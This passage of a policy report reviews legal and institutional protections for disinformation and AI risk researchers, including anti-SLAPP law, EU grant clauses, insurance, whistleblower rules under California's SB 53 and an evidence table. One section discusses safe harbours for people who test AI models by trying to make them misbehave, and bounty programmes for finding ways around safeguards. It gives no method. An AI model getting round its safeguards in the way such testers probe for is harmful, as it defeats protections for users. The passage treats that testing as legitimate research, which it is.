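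CCDH won dismissal of X's lawsuit in less than eight months, the clearest success for a group in this field. The win depended on X having sued in California, because the Ninth Circuit, unlike the appeals court that covers Texas, applies much of the state's anti-SLAPP law in federal court. It also depended on the judge dismissing X's hacking claim under the ordinary rules, because state anti-SLAPP laws don't apply to federal claims. These laws also don't stop congressional subpoenas or threatening letters, and few of the legal threats in Doe and Whittaker's survey led to a lawsuit.

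The HIIG report's three proposals for Europe include quickly writing the EU's anti-SLAPP directive into national law and extending it to disinformation researchers and nonprofits. The deadline for national laws passed in May 2026. The directive already protects anyone who takes part in public debate, including academics, so extending it to purely domestic cases, which it leaves out, would be more useful.

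The European Commission would also set up emergency legal help with a network of fact-checkers, modelled on a scheme for journalists. Unlike the American funds, it would be backed by a public body. It could also cause trouble where governments treat foreign money as a threat. The same report describes a Hungarian bill that would classify fact-checkers and their funders as foreign agents, and the bill's supporters could cite a lawyer paid by the EU as another example of foreign funding.

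HIIG's most original idea is a clause in EU research grants that would require institutions to support and publicly defend their grantees when someone attacks them over disinformation work. A university would then have to plan its response before a crisis, when its leaders are less frightened. The clause would need an exception for research misconduct, since no university should have to defend fabricated data. According to HIIG's report, the Knight Foundation already supports its American grantees this way.

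### Addresses, names and colleagues

Removing personal data works best before an attack. A university can take down a phone number or an office location, as the Dutch universities did, but it can't delete copies or change public property records. Harassers probably used property records to find the new home of one professor in Doerfler's study. Wandt and Küter note that residents at risk in Germany can ask officials to block access to their details in the address register. A similar block on property records would have helped that professor more than anything the university could do.

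Researchers can also leave their names off their work, as CITR's frightened noncitizen members did. The Election Integrity Partnership's students were named on theirs. When only the institution is named, the people involved lose credit, and junior researchers need credit most. One solution is to publish the leaders' names and give the others a private letter confirming what they did.

This protects people from strangers but not from courts, as the order for Media Matters' staff lists showed. Opposing lawyers may obtain any internal record of who did the work.

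Colleagues often provide the help that institutions don't. Tromble said that almost everyone she and Searles interviewed found the isolation the hardest part. Henschel reports interviews with health and environmental researchers, who often got emotional and practical support from peers and found their universities' legal departments "not very supportive". Friends can also take over a target's inbox and save the messages as evidence, so the target doesn't have to read them.

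In a guide written with the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026) advises people to work in pairs or teams on risky subjects. It offers to help independent researchers in a crisis even if they aren't members, and can find lawyers to check a report for defamation, free of charge, before it is published. That check costs little compared with a lawsuit, and it also catches mistakes. But the coalition depends on people being willing to associate with it, and the visa policy weakened it when its members most needed it.

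In November 2022, the NSF awarded $5 million over two years to a team led by Tromble to develop a rapid response system for experts facing coordinated abuse, with a focus on women journalists (Sloan, 2022, *The National Science Foundation Awards $5 Million to IDDP Team*). The award was more than 16 times the combined total of the two public grants to the researchers' legal fund.

### Insurance

At the Consortium's launch, Alex Abdo of the Knight Institute advised researchers at nonprofits to get insurance for legal costs if they could. Such a policy pays for lawyers, up to a limit, when someone sues over published work. Insurers generally refuse to cover a dispute that the customer already knows about, so the policy has to be in place before a dispute starts.

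No record turned up of an insurer paying for a disinformation or AI risk researcher's defence. In the only documented case, insurers refused to cover Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project after OpenAI's subpoena. Reporters Shield offers an alternative. It covers investigative journalists' legal fees, trains them to handle complaints and reviews their stories before publication. According to GIJN, it started with $9 million from USAID, the US foreign aid agency, and $2 million from private donors. The US government closed USAID in 2025, so a similar fund for researchers would need money from elsewhere, but it would not have to turn people away because news coverage had made them look risky.

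### Safe harbours for testing AI models

AI companies' terms of service usually forbid attempts to make a model misbehave, which safety testers often have to do. The company can suspend a tester's account and might sue. In March 2024 more than 20 researchers, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposed a safe harbour with a legal part and a technical part. Under the legal part, companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed their rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical part, they would not suspend testers' accounts for such research. They could do this by, for example, letting universities vet testers and giving anyone suspended a proper appeal.

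One of the proposers, the film artist Reid Southen, had already lost accounts at Midjourney while testing whether its image generator reproduced stills from films. Hundreds of people signed a letter supporting the proposal.

Companies have adopted some of the proposal. Several had already promised not to pursue people who reported ordinary security flaws, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered outsiders money for finding ways around their models' safeguards. But these programmes have often been open only to people the company invited or accepted, sometimes on condition of confidentiality. Testers who need a company's approval have good reason to avoid annoying it. It is unclear whether any leading developer has adopted both parts of the proposal for everyone who follows the rules.

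A safe harbour also protects a researcher only against the company that grants it. It would not have affected OpenAI's subpoenas, which concerned the recipients' campaigning and funding.

### Whistleblowers and SB 53

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, gives some employees of large AI developers legal protection from retaliation if they report, in good faith, a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees who win a case can recover legal fees, according to the bill's summary on CalMatters. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the person reporting monthly updates, and give directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

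The main weakness of California's AI safety law is its narrow definition of an employee. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that late amendments limited protection to people in critical safety roles, excluding thousands of other staff as well as freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members. A panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to tell them their rights, but also finds its coverage too narrow.

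California employees whom SB 53 does not cover still have some protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an older state law protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. A sales manager who learned that a developer had lied to the state about its safety practices would probably be protected. The same manager would have much less protection if they learned of a dangerous model whose release broke no law, which is the situation SB 53 was meant to cover.

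Most contractors and outside evaluators fall outside both laws. Many AI risk researchers work at universities, nonprofits and testing organisations, so the best-known legal protection in their field does not cover them. There is no known public case under SB 53's whistleblower rules, but the law took effect less than a year ago, and successful use of an anonymous channel would leave no public trace.

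### What the records show

| Protection | Main threat | Documented use | Failure or missing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| University support team | Abuse, threats, pressure on the employer | Security measures for 59 Dutch staff in a year | No record of who adopted the Consortium's toolkit |
| National helpline | Abuse, isolation | Weekly contacts in Germany | No record of whether callers continued their work |
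| Employer's lawyers | Lawsuits, subpoenas | Stanford, to dismissal | The election programme closed anyway |
| Outside lawyers | Subpoenas, government action | Stay of the visa policy | Could not restore access to Facebook |
| Anti-SLAPP law | Lawsuits over speech | CCDH, in under eight months | Not available to Media Matters in Texas |
| Removal of personal data | Doxxing | Dutch universities | Cannot reach copies or public records |
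| Publishing without individual names | Abuse, visa measures | CITR's report | A court can order a list of staff |
| Peer network | Isolation | CITR's offers of help | Members withdrew when membership felt dangerous |
| Insurance | Legal costs | No record | Insurers refused the Midas Project |
| AI safe harbour | Account bans, lawsuits by AI companies | Partial, for chosen testers | Full adoption unclear |
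| SB 53 | Retaliation by an employer | No record | Leaves out contractors and outside evaluators |

We found no controlled evaluation of any of these protections. Participants at the Berlin workshop called research on hostility to scientists "fragmented and anecdotal". Callers carrying on with their work doesn't show that a helpline was effective, because some would have continued without help. According to a representative survey that Henschel describes, many German scientists who met hostility responded by engaging more with the public.

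A proper trial would also need more cases than most countries have. If, to use invented figures, 30% of targeted researchers drop their subject without support and 15% do so with it, a trial would need about 118 people in each group, or 236 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Netherlands takes four years to record that many cases requiring security measures. Several countries would have to pool their data, and Scicomm-Support already belongs to a network that includes helplines in the Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Norway. The helplines could start by asking every caller the same few questions a year after the call.

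Most of the known successes went to people who were already better protected than their colleagues. Starbird said at the Consortium's launch that tenure had given her resources and security that less established researchers might not have. Stanford could spend millions. In the CITR case, the American professors used their names, while most of the noncitizens who described changing their work did so anonymously. The stay is an important exception because it protects every noncitizen the policy covered, but it is temporary. Platform staff on short contracts rarely appear in these records.

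### Protection without secrecy

Critics of the field can fairly object that these protections could also shield researchers from questions they ought to answer. A legal fund could help a lab hide its dealings with officials, and a support team could treat a valid complaint about bad methods as harassment. Workshop participants in Berlin listed how to distinguish criticism from harassment among their unsolved problems.

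A university can deal with part of this harassment by having its security staff handle threats and its ordinary research misconduct process handle complaints about the research, even when both arrive in the same email. It can then consider a valid complaint on its merits without excusing the threat that came with it.

Researchers can have a lawyer and still answer questions. Starbird needed legal advice for her House interview, but she travelled across the country to attend and answered questions on the record, and the House Judiciary Committee published the transcript. The Election Integrity Partnership could have gone further from the start by publishing its tickets after each election, with students' names and private individuals' details removed. Critics would still have objected to the reports it sent to platforms, but they could not have presented the tickets as secret, and the claim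 about 22 million censored tweets would have been easier to refute.

Disclosing funders could have the same effect. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was paying its critics, and it could have learned most of that from a public list of each group's large donors, without a subpoena. The European Union already links protection to disclosure by requiring researchers who want non-public platform data to reveal their funding and publish their results. Legal defence funds could ask the groups they help to list their major funders and their contacts with governments and platforms.

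Any such rule should keep private information such as home addresses, the names of junior staff, small donors, and conversations with confidential sources. Even limited disclosure has risks, because hostile people can use a list of funders to decide whom to pressure next, and funders may distance themselves, as one of the Global Disinformation Index's did when it asked for its logo to be removed. A group that depends on one or two foundations could lose its income this way, so it would be fairer to start with larger organisations, which can better afford to lose a funder.
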